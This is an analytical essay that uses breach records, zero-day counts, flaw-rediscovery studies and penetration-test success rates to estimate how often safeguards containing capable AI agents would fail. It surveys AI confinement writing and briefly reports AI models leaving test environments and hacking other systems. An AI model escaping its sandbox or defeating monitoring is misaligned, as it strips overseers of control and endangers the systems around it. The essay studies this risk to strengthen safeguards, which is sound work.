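# What computer security breach records imply about safeguards for capable AI

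## The argument from breach records to AI safeguards

A computer security breach happens when someone gets into a computer system, or out of a restricted part of one, against the wishes of the people who run it. Companies, governments and researchers have kept records of breaches for decades, and these mostly document failures of security. They include lists of software flaws that attackers used, reports by professionals that organisations hired to break in, and measurements of how long intruders went unnoticed.

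AI developers now depend on much the same kinds of barrier. They run AI agents (systems that act on a computer by themselves in pursuit of a goal) inside restricted environments and watch what the agents do. These barriers do not always hold. In August 2026, Egan reported for CNN in *Godfather of AI* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and hacked into other systems. The question is how far breach records can help predict how well the newer barriers will hold.

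A safeguard here means any measure meant to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. A capable AI is one that can find and exploit software flaws at least as well as a skilled human professional.

### The argument in premises

The argument from the breach records runs like this:

1. Barriers that people built to stop skilled attackers have often failed.
2. AI safeguards are barriers of this kind.
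3. A capable AI is at least as skilled as those attackers.
4. So people should expect AI safeguards to fail often, unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise.

This conclusion is only a default, and someone can reject it for a particular safeguard by pointing to a feature that the failed barriers lacked. The argument concerns what would happen if an AI system tried to break out for any reason, however mundane, and does not assume that AI systems want to. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) notes that AI models, unlike ordinary software, do not behave predictably even for their own designers, so a model that behaved well in testing may still misbehave later without being attacked. He describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

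The argument relies on a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of 100 comparable barriers failed within a year, 30% is a sensible starting estimate for the next one, and evidence about that particular barrier then moves the estimate up or down. The starting estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. An AI developer's test environment is at once new software, a restricted environment for untrusted programs and a high-stakes security system, and these classes may have different base rates.

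Safeguards also come in two main sorts, and different records bear on each. Containment limits what a system can reach or change, whatever it attempts. Monitoring means watching what a system does so that people can notice harmful action and stop it. Monitoring can prevent harm even after containment fails, as when a guard catches a burglar who got through a locked door. A record of escapes is therefore not by itself evidence of harm. But monitoring works only if someone notices and reacts in time.

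### The security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no public fix, and an exploited zero-day is one that attackers used before the fix came out. Defenders who install every update promptly are still exposed to zero-days, so these flaws are very important for judging barriers at their best.

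Organisations also pay people to attack them. In a penetration test, professionals try, with permission, to break into an organisation's systems and then report how they did it. A red team plays the attacker, usually with a set goal and without warning most of the defenders, so that it tests how well the defenders detect and respond to an attack as well as how secure the systems are.

One form of containment is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which untrusted code runs with limited access to the rest of the machine or network. Web browsers use sandboxes to run each page's code. Another form is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a program called a hypervisor keeps separate from other virtual machines on the same hardware. An escape means gaining access from inside a sandbox or virtual machine to something outside it. An air gap means that a protected system has no network connection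 to the outside. Monitoring is usually measured by dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery.

### What to count failures against

The word "often" in the first premise has no meaning without a denominator. Failures can be counted per attempt, per system, per year or per hour of attacker effort.

Suppose a company records ten escapes from its sandbox in a year. If ten million programs ran in the sandbox that year, one program in a million escaped. If only twelve skilled teams seriously tried to get out and ten succeeded, the failure rate was 83%. If the teams spent 20,000 hours between them, each escape took about 2,000 hours of expert work on average. All of these figures can be true of the same sandbox. A company that hosts ordinary customers' programs will care about the one-in-a-million rate, but nearly all of those programs made no attempt to escape, so a company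 that wants to hold a capable AI should care much more about the other two figures.

Breach records usually capture a barrier's failures more completely than the attempts against it. An attacker who gives up has little reason to report it, and the defender may never learn of the attempt. Failures can go unrecorded too. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) pointed out that the public cannot know whether incidents like those AI companies disclosed this summer had happened a hundred times during the year. Missing failures make a barrier look too strong, missing attempts make it look too weak, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel.

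### Repeated attempts

Even a very good barrier is likely to fail if enough attempts are made on it. Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets through. The chance that the attempt does not get through is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not alter the chances of any other, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

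1 − (1 − p)^n

If a barrier stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts (p = 0.1%) and faces 1,000 attempts (n = 1,000), the chance that it stops them all is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
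| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the risk of any attack succeeding in 1,000 attempts down to 1%, each attempt must have only about a one in 100,000 chance of success. This arithmetic is behind the security proverb that an attacker only has to succeed once. Rescorla gives the proverb as one reason AI companies cannot reliably keep a model's standing instructions secret.

Real attempts are seldom independent, and this can greatly change the chance that at least one succeeds. Two extreme cases show how, both still with 1,000 attempts and a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. In the first, a builder has made 1,000 barriers. One has a flaw that every attempt would hit, the rest are perfect, and nobody knows which one is flawed. If an attacker picks a barrier at random, 1,000 attempts on it have the same 0.1% chance of success as a single attempt, because either all of them would succeed or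 none would. In the second, the barrier is a combination lock with 1,000 settings, and the attacker tries each setting once. Each try has a 0.1% chance of being the right one, but the attacker is certain to open the lock within 1,000 tries.

The same p and the same n are therefore compatible with a total risk of 0.1%, 63% or 100%. The average number of successes is one in all three cases, but the successes are bunched differently. The flawed barrier nearly always gives no successes and very occasionally gives 1,000. A company that puts the same safeguard around every copy of its model is closer to the flawed-barrier case than to the textbook one, so it may see a long clean record and then many failures together.

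Attackers and defenders also learn. If an attacker's chance of success stays at 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. If the chance per attempt climbs steadily from 0.1% to 1% over those attempts, the overall chance is more than 99%. If it starts at 0.1% but halves after every hundred attempts because defenders notice the attempts and repair what they find, the overall chance is about 18%. Making these repairs possible is a large part of the value of monitoring.

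A deeper difficulty is that a barrier has no single p. It has one for ordinary traffic and another for each sort of attacker, and years of trouble-free ordinary use are very weak evidence about the values for attackers. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, illustrates this with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Suppose that 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make the program misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. An intelligent adversary who understands the program might still find one, because the adversary does not choose inputs at random.

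Defenders often respond to these problems by adding layers of protection, but layers help much less when their failures are correlated. Three layers that each stop nine attacks in ten would together let through one in a thousand if their failures were independent. If the same attacks get through all three layers, they let through one in ten, the same as a single layer. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, one character proposes to protect a password file by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. The other asks why she does not use seven keys in seven places, then explains that the chance of getting the seventh key is not independent of the chance of getting the first two, because an attacker who has found both has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Each additional layer also adds code, which may itself contain the flaw.

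Yudkowsky wants a main line of defence that rests on as few assumptions as possible, with other layers behind it. For passwords, that means storing only a scrambled form that the system itself cannot reverse, so that reading the file does not by itself give a thief the passwords. I think a "specific reason to think otherwise" would have to look like this.

### How AI safety writers took up the comparison

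The idea of confining AI systems came from philosophy before it came from security engineering. David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would develop very intelligent systems inside a sealed simulated world. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011, in a 2012 journal issue) recast this as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he still thought long-term confinement was unlikely and hoped to win researchers "a little more time".

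Some of the borrowed material came from long-standing security research on covert channels, which are ways of passing information through something not designed for the purpose. Yampolskiy's example is a program that sends Morse code by controlling a cooling fan. MIRI (2014) cited this research as successful work done decades ahead, and so as a precedent for starting on AI safety early. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) then linked containment to testing. It argued that prudent developers will want to test an AI of human-level ability before they use it, and that the tests themselves may be risky. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) followed with guidelines for sandboxing software that would guard against leaks, manipulation of the staff and cyberattacks from inside the container.

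*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) makes the early argument most similar to the numbered one. It lists picked locks, prison escapes, robbed vaults and hacked computers, and concludes that every security system eventually fails. It adds that ordinary security aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas safety for a superintelligent system requires that none succeed, because there may be no second chance.

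The list of failures is weaker evidence than it looks because it omits how many attempts each barrier faced. By the formula above, a barrier that stops all but one attempt in a million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million attempts, and it would then be listed alongside barriers that fail easily. The advice to wait longer if a system has not failed yet also means that no observation could contradict the argument. The point about second chances is better. If one failure is intolerable, the total risk over all attempts matters, and that can be high even when the risk per attempt is low.

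In 2017, Yudkowsky mostly explained why barriers fail and gave few numbers. He took the term "security mindset" from the security writer Bruce Schneier and applied it to AI. He argued that a system should wait for an operator's approval before it uses a new capability, so that safety does not depend on the operator pressing a stop button fast enough. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that builders cannot add security to a finished product, and that secure systems have to do less. Its example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and which, according to Yudkowsky, cannot do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does.

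A separate argument is that containment is impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. This result concerns programs in general, so it does not establish how often a particular barrier around a particular system will fail, which is what a base rate estimates.

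*Guillotine* (2025) describes a hypervisor designed to isolate malicious AI systems. It refers readers to Yampolskiy for the earlier debate and claims to be the first paper to work out AI confinement at the level of computer systems. If so, the comparison with computer security was more than a decade old before anyone specified the barrier in detail.

### Where the argument can break

The strength of the argument depends on whether the attackers and defended systems in breach records are comparable to those in the AI case. The third premise is true almost by definition, since a capable AI is one with professional skill at finding and using flaws. But skill is only part of a threat model, which is security engineers' term for a description of who the attackers are, what they can do and what they want. Human attackers and AI agents may differ in patience, number, fear of getting caught and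 where they start. As for the defended systems, much of the record concerns commercial software that had to serve many users and do many things, and security specialists still disagree about whether a purpose-built AI safeguard belongs in that class.

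## Zero-day flaws in use, their lifetimes and whether they run out

Updates give no protection against zero-days, so counts of exploited ones show better than most breach figures how commercial software holds up when its users have made no mistake. The counts also bear on whether defenders can use up the supply of flaws by finding and fixing them, which security researchers have debated for more than twenty years. The answer matters for AI safeguards because a sandbox is itself software. If flaws run out, patient testing can eventually make a sandbox trustworthy; otherwise, there will probably be flaws left for a capable AI inside it to find.

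### The yearly counts

The main public count of exploited zero-days comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reported 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021 and was lower before then.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
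| All exploited zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In operating systems (desktop and mobile) | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| On mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Used by groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Used by criminals for money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google's team combines its own investigations with outside reports that it considers reliable but cannot always confirm. Every flaw in the 2025 set now has a fix. The count includes only zero-days that someone has detected, so it misses those that attackers are still using in secret. The totals also change as old cases come to light. Google first reported 75 for 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds drop in zero-day exploitation in 2024* (2025), and now reports 78.

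These are counts of flaws, not of attacks or victims. An attack on a modern phone may need several flaws in a row, and an attack that uses three adds three to the total. Charrier and colleagues give this as one reason the mobile figure rose from 9 to 15. A single flaw can also expose many organisations. In 2025 attackers got into Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large companies use to run their operations, weeks before a fix existed, and later sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations. That campaign added at most two flaws to the count.

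The count also has no denominator, because nobody knows how many times attackers looked for a zero-day and failed, or how many products they tried. Ninety is a minimum for the number of ways attackers had into fully updated software in one year, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for any particular barrier. Twenty vendors had exactly one exploited zero-day each, so the problem extends beyond a few notoriously weak products.

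### Who used the flaws, and on what

Google could tie only 42 of the 2025 flaws, fewer than half, to a type of user, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026). It firmly attributed 15 to companies that sell spyware, 12 to states and nine to criminals, and was less certain about the other six. This was the first year in which Google attributed more flaws to spyware companies than to states. Customers of these companies can pay to use a flaw without having the skill to find one.

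Almost half of the 2025 flaws (43 of 90) were in products made for organisations, the highest share so far. Of these, 21 were in security and networking products. Fourteen of the 90 were in devices at the edge of a company's network, such as routers and firewalls. Charrier and colleagues think this figure is too low, because such devices seldom run software that would detect an intruder. So putting more security products around an AI system can also add flaws, often in programs with high privileges.

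Browsers, by contrast, made up less than 10% of the exploited zero-days in 2025, or at most eight flaws, down markedly from 2021 and 2022. Browser makers have put a lot of work into hardening, which makes flaws more difficult to exploit, and Google's team takes the fall as a sign that this work is succeeding. The team also thinks that attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count without making browsers safer.

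Some other evidence favours hardening as the explanation. Attackers on phones have begun to use chains of three or more flaws, which they would be unlikely to do if one were enough. The browser sandbox escapes from 2025 that Google analysed all went through the underlying operating system or hardware rather than the browser's own sandbox code. If hardening is the main cause, browsers are one of the better examples of a widely used barrier that improved under constant attack, although attackers still got through.

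### How long a flaw stays secret

A flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone finds it, and then for more years while only an attacker knows of it. The second period is very hard to study because people who hold zero-days do not usually share them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the US research organisation RAND, uses information from a private group of vulnerability researchers about more than 200 zero-day exploits that the group had held between 2002 and 2016.

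Flaws in this collection stayed out of public knowledge for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict a long or short life and found none. They also estimated that someone else finds and publishes about 5.7% of privately stockpiled flaws each year. This rate and the 6.9-year average come from different calculations and are not interchangeable, since a constant 5.7% a year would mean an average life of about 17 years. The group typically needed about 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw.

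In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock*. They collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and looked for flaws that two parties had reported independently. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found again within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

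The gap between 6% and 15–20% matters to governments that keep zero-days for their own use, because they have to judge how likely a rival is to find the same ones. The lower figure makes secrecy look much safer. But the two studies looked at different flaws, so neither rate applies to all flaws. The RAND data came from one group's private collection, which may have been rich in flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported to the makers of heavily searched programs, which are by definition flaws that ordinary searchers can find. The RAND figure is probably more relevant to a barrier that has to stop a very skilled attacker, and it is more worrying because it implies that defenders are less likely to find the flaws such an attacker holds.

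Both studies also describe searches by people using tools from 2017 or earlier. Some flaws last much longer than either data set could show. *Исследователи пытаются понять, сколько уязвимостей обнаружила Claude Mythos* (2026), a report in the Russian magazine Хакер, lists three old flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The flaws had been in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD for 27 and 17 years, and in the video software FFmpeg for 16. Anthropic picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how long flaws last on average, but they show that very old flaws survive in programs that many skilled people have read.

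### Sparse or dense

The benefit of fixing a flaw depends on how many are left. Dan Geer, a security researcher, made this argument in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, his keynote at the 2014 Black Hat security conference. If flaws are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable part of what attackers could use, but if they are dense, one more fix makes no real difference. Geer proposed that the US government buy zero-days at ten times the going price and publish them all, though he accepted that this would only work if flaws were not too dense.

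In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla doubted that fixing flaws was achieving much. He used a US government database to test whether discoveries in a given program slow down as the program ages, as they should if the supply of flaws is running low. He could not rule out that the rate stays constant for long periods. Publishing a flaw alerts attackers to it, and some users never install the fix. If the supply does not shrink noticeably and nobody else was about to find the same flaw, the benefit of publishing it may not outweigh the harm.

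Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which followed OpenBSD, the security-minded operating system that Yudkowsky used as an example, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. They worked out when each flaw had entered the code so that they could separate old flaws from newly added ones. About 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start of the study, and people reported fewer of these as time went on. But the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of the original flaws was at least 2.6 years.

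The two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenBSD changed little, with 61% of its code at the end of the study unaltered since before the study began. A commercial product that gains features every few months also gains flaws, so the total can hold steady even if defenders are clearing flaws out of the old code. Flaws might therefore run out in a small program that its owners leave alone, but never in a large one that keeps growing. This is encouraging for someone who can build a small, stable sandbox, but much less so for someone who has to rely on a whole commercial operating system.

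Neither study had a good measure of how hard people were looking. A constant number of reports might mean that the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, or that it is shrinking while more people search. A falling number might mean only that people have lost interest in searching. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw entered the system in about 1999, so it was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The decline they reported was in flaws that people could find at the time.

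### Anderson's example

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, illustrated the defender's problem with a simple numerical example. In his example, a large program has a million flaws, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker can test for 1,000 hours, while the defender, who has a large organisation, can test for ten million.

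If a system has a million flaws and each turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing, testers find about one flaw every 1,000 hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one flaw. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000 and fixes them all. The attacker will almost certainly still get in, because the defender has fixed only 1% of the flaws and so has just a 1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker found.

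More exactly, the chance that someone finds a particular flaw in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000), where e is about 2.718. This shows what happens as the defender's effort grows:

| Defender's hours | Flaws found | Chance of having found the attacker's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 million | about 95,000 | 10% |
| 1 billion | about 632,000 | 63% |
| 10 billion | all but about 45 | over 99.99% |

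At first the number of flaws found grows almost in proportion to the effort, and it levels off only when the defender has put in about a billion hours. Until then a defender can report more and more fixes while the attacker's prospects hardly change, because those prospects depend on the share of the flaws that the defender has found. Past that point, the defender wins very quickly. If the attacker's hours grow by the same factor as the defender's, the defender's position worsens before it improves. With a hundred times the effort on both sides, the attacker ends up with about 37 flaws that the defender missed, but with a thousand times the effort, usually none.

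Real programs are messier than this because some flaws are easy to find and others extremely hard. Testers remove the easy ones first and then make slower progress. In a later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson drew on models of software reliability in which the failure rate of a large program with such a mixture of flaws is inversely proportional to the hours of testing already done. Ten times the testing then gives a tenth of the failures, without the sudden victory shown in the last row of the table.

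The example also assumes that both sides search at random. The 1% is too high if the attacker knows where the defender has looked and can look elsewhere. If both sides use the same tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the 1% is too low. The second case better describes a company that tests its own sandbox with the AI model it intends to hold there, and it favours the defender. That advantage may not last once a different or more capable model goes into the sandbox.

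### What happened in 2026

In 2026 defenders put far more effort into finding flaws, because AI models became good at it. The best documented case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April to give about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also have tools for finding flaws.

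CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public register of software flaws, and several organisations count its entries. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reported that the total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 figure. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 that afternoon, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. The central forecast from FIRST, an association of security response teams, had been about 59,000, with a range up to nearly 118,000 (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026).

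The rise was steeper for single products. Google released 3,686 security fixes for the desktop version of Chrome between January and October, against 270 in all of 2025, according to NDTV (2026). Microsoft went from 1,209 fixes to 4,265 and Oracle from 1,379 to 3,561. The companies found many of these flaws themselves. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update in July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). The equivalent update a year earlier had 11 fixes.

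Some of the increase in CVE entries comes from record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) mentions that two large cataloguers had been adding old records, and also that there is more software than before. Automatic numbering inflates the total too. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) cites Google's example of about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), among which Google saw no exploited zero-day. These effects do not explain the increase for Chrome, where one company was counting its own fixes.

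It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to AI. A VulnCheck manager attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching, but CVE entries have no standard field for recording whether AI helped find a flaw, and NDTV reports that VulnCheck could credit only 1,061 flaws to AI in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. These figures are a fair check on the publicity around Glasswing, but as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, they miss a good deal because outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco found in their own products and fixed quietly are not counted.

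### How many of the flaws attackers used

Attackers exploited only a small share of the disclosed flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has the fullest figures, covering January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's summary of it, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that Google saw attacks on one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

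Other organizations that count exploited flaws get different shares. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that it has confirmed attackers used. It had added 283 by the time of NDTV's report, about 0.3% of those published. VulnCheck accepts many more cases. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck has added 1,363 this year, or about 1.4%. These figures will all rise because evidence of an attack often surfaces months later.

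The number of exploited flaws can rise even if their share stays low. VulnCheck describes its 1.4% share as stable, and at a stable share, twice as many flaws would mean twice as many exploited. The CISA list showed no increase in July, but by 27 November it had grown by 324 entries, 45% more than the 2025 figure used by KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Google suggests that most of the growth came from flaws that already had a fix. Attackers can study a fix to work out the flaw, but the resulting attacks work only on people who have not updated.

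Zero-days rose less, from an average of about 8 a month in 2025 to about 11 a month from January to August 2026. Even this increase depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). If the average for the eight months was 11, the other seven averaged nine or ten, and a rise from eight to nine or ten could easily be chance. August might be the start of a larger rise or just an unusual month. Attackers have at least begun to use AI to develop zero-day exploits. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first exploit of this kind by an attacker that Google believed AI had helped to develop.

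### Two readings of the surge

The hopeful view is that flaws are finite and defenders are using them up. Once Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, attackers can no longer use it against an updated browser, and AI lets a program's owner search all of it repeatedly. This may already be happening in one part of the Linux kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reported that in November Torvalds, who leads Linux development, passed on word from the maintainer of a component called BPF that fixes there were outpacing new reports, and said that the tide might be starting to turn. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* adds that the announcement gave no counts, and that Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not got that far.

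The other reading is that the stock of flaws was always far larger than anyone had measured, and AI has only revealed its size. Chrome is the best evidence. In 2025, browser zero-days were at a historic low and 270 Chrome flaws were fixed, which looked like a success for defenders. People then searched it with better tools and fixed 3,686 flaws in ten months, more than thirteen times as many. They could not have found so many if earlier searching had nearly exhausted the supply, so Chrome was still in the upper rows of Anderson's table. Not all of these flaws would have been useful to an attacker, but the low number of detected attacks in 2025 evidently had little to do with how many flaws there were.

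One AI model's search of Firefox also left many flaws for a later model to find. Mozilla, which makes the browser, found 271 flaws in version 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The overall monthly number of disclosures had not levelled off by November either. Google's ratio of one in 431 implies about 61,000 disclosures by the end of August, so CVE.ICU's mid-November total would mean nearly 15,000 a month since then, well above the August figure. This is only approximate, because the two sources do not count in exactly the same way.

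Finding a flaw also does not reduce the number that remain until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of its open-source searches, which on 2 November listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, including some that nobody had checked, and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. Meanwhile, new code and hurried fixes can add more flaws.

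The evidence so far favours the second reading, at least for large programs. Geer's dense case could still be wrong, because a stock of flaws much larger than expected can still run out if the search is much faster. Events in 2026 have shown that nobody could have told from the earlier record how many flaws were left, because a long period with few discoveries mostly reflected the limits of the people and tools searching for them.

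The number of zero-days known to be exploited each year is very weak evidence of how many usable flaws remain. An attacker needs only one flaw, or one chain of flaws, to get into a target and has no reason to use more. The count therefore depends on how many operations attackers run and how many of those are detected. It could stay near 90 a year whether a thousand usable flaws remained or a million.

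### Figures that would settle it

We can't use the total number of published flaws to choose between the two readings, because it depends on how much people search. A better measure would be the number of new flaws found per unit of effort. Each month, the same model would search the same code with the same amount of computing, after the code's owners had fixed the flaws found earlier. If the number falls steadily towards zero, the model is running out of flaws it can find. A more capable model could then search the same code. If it also finds little, few flaws remain. Another jump like the one in Firefox would mean that the first model had missed flaws that were beyond its ability.

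The overlap between independent searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws a program has. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching and marking some, then counting how many in the next catch are marked. If two teams each find 1,000 flaws and 500 are the same, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 500, or 2,000. If only ten are the same, the estimate is 100,000.

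In 2026 there were signs that searchers were often finding the same flaws. According to Kundu's *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*, Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" in reports to the Linux security list. VulnCheck also found cases where maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Such overlap suggests a small stock of flaws only if the searchers work in different ways, and Torvalds's explanation was that people were using the same AI tools. Two teams with identical tools might find the same 1,000 flaws and conclude that there were no others, even if the program contained 99,000 more that their tools could not detect.

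Anthropic's tally does not currently show how often outsiders find the same flaws. It lists more than 1,600 "duplicate" entries, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, although VulnCheck read them as flaws that somebody else had found first. Flaws that outsiders already knew about can appear as "withdrawn", but so can entries that Anthropic retracted for other reasons. A separate count of outside rediscoveries, with dates, would allow a new comparison with the 2017 figures of 6% and 15–20%.

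The age of the flaws would help too. If defenders are clearing out old code, a growing share of the flaws they find should come from code written in the past year or two. Ozment and Schechter's method could be used to measure that share. Researchers could also split Google's counts for 2026 and 2027 between products that their owners have searched heavily with AI and products that they have not. If searching is using up the supply of flaws, zero-days should become rarer in the first group than in the second. Chrome alone will not be enough, because all browsers together had at most eight exploited zero-days in 2025, and a fall from a number that small could be due to luck or to attackers hiding their exploits better.

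## How often professional testers break in

Penetration testers record their failed attempts as well as their successes, so their results can give a failure rate, which counts of exploited zero-days cannot. One company that sells tests has published success rates above 90%. The tests were mostly on the networks of large organisations, and testing companies define success differently, so these rates are only limited evidence that a few professionals can get through almost any barrier in a week or two.

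### What counts as breaking in

Before a penetration test, the client approves the target machines and the types of test, according to *What is penetration testing*, an introduction by Positive Technologies, a Russian company that sells such tests. Testers look for flaws only to reach an agreed goal, so they do not try to list every flaw in the system. Some clients name events they could not tolerate, such as the theft of funds. In the projects behind Positive Technologies' *Cybercriminals Can Penetrate 93% of Local Company Networks*, the testers stopped one step short of causing these events.

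An external test starts from the internet. An internal test starts on the client's internal network, which connects its staff computers and servers, for example with an ordinary employee's access. According to Positive Technologies' *Results of penetration tests in 2022*, the usual goal of an external test is to reach the internal network, and the goal of an internal test is to gain the highest privileges. In most large organisations this means controlling the system that manages everyone's accounts, which lets someone open, change or switch off almost anything on the network.

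*Under the Hoodie 2018* (2018), a report by the American security company Rapid7, uses a lower standard for success. Rapid7 surveyed its testers about 268 engagements, and in 84% of them the testers had exploited at least one flaw in a system in live use. One exploited flaw on an unimportant server would be enough to count. Rapid7 adds that its testers do not gain administrative control of a network quite every time.

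| Testers and period | Sample | From outside | From inside | Average time to enter from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies, 2018 | – | 92% entered | 100% full control | – |
| Positive Technologies, 2019 | 28 projects | 93% entered | – | 4 days |
| Positive Technologies, mid-2020 to mid-2021 | 45 projects | 93% entered | 100% full control | 2 days |
| Positive Technologies, mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 30 organisations | 96% entered | 100% full control | 5 days |
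| Positive Technologies, 2023 | 28 organisations | 96% entered | 100% full control | 10 days |
| Rapid7, 2018 report | 268 engagements | 84% exploited a flaw (all tests) | 96% exploited a flaw | – |

Rapid7's 84% covers internal and external tests together, so its rate for external tests alone must have been lower. Its 96% is for internal tests, but Rapid7 also counts a test as internal if the tester gains access to the local network along the way, so some of these tests had already partly succeeded before they counted as internal. Positive Technologies' 100% is a much stronger result than Rapid7's 96%, because it measures how often testers took full control of the network, while Rapid7's figure measures how often they exploited at least one flaw.

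The year-to-year differences in Positive Technologies' entry rates mean very little. In 2019 its testers got into 26 of 28 companies. Even if those companies were a random sample of its clients, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 76% to 99%, which includes every entry rate in the series.

The perfect record in internal tests is similarly limited by the small number of tests. The 2021–22 results cover 53 tests, and a single failure made up 4% of the external ones, which implies about 25 external tests and 28 internal ones. If one network in ten could have kept the testers out, they would still have had about a 5% chance of breaking into all 28. The perfect results in other years make a failure rate that high unlikely, at least for clients of this kind.

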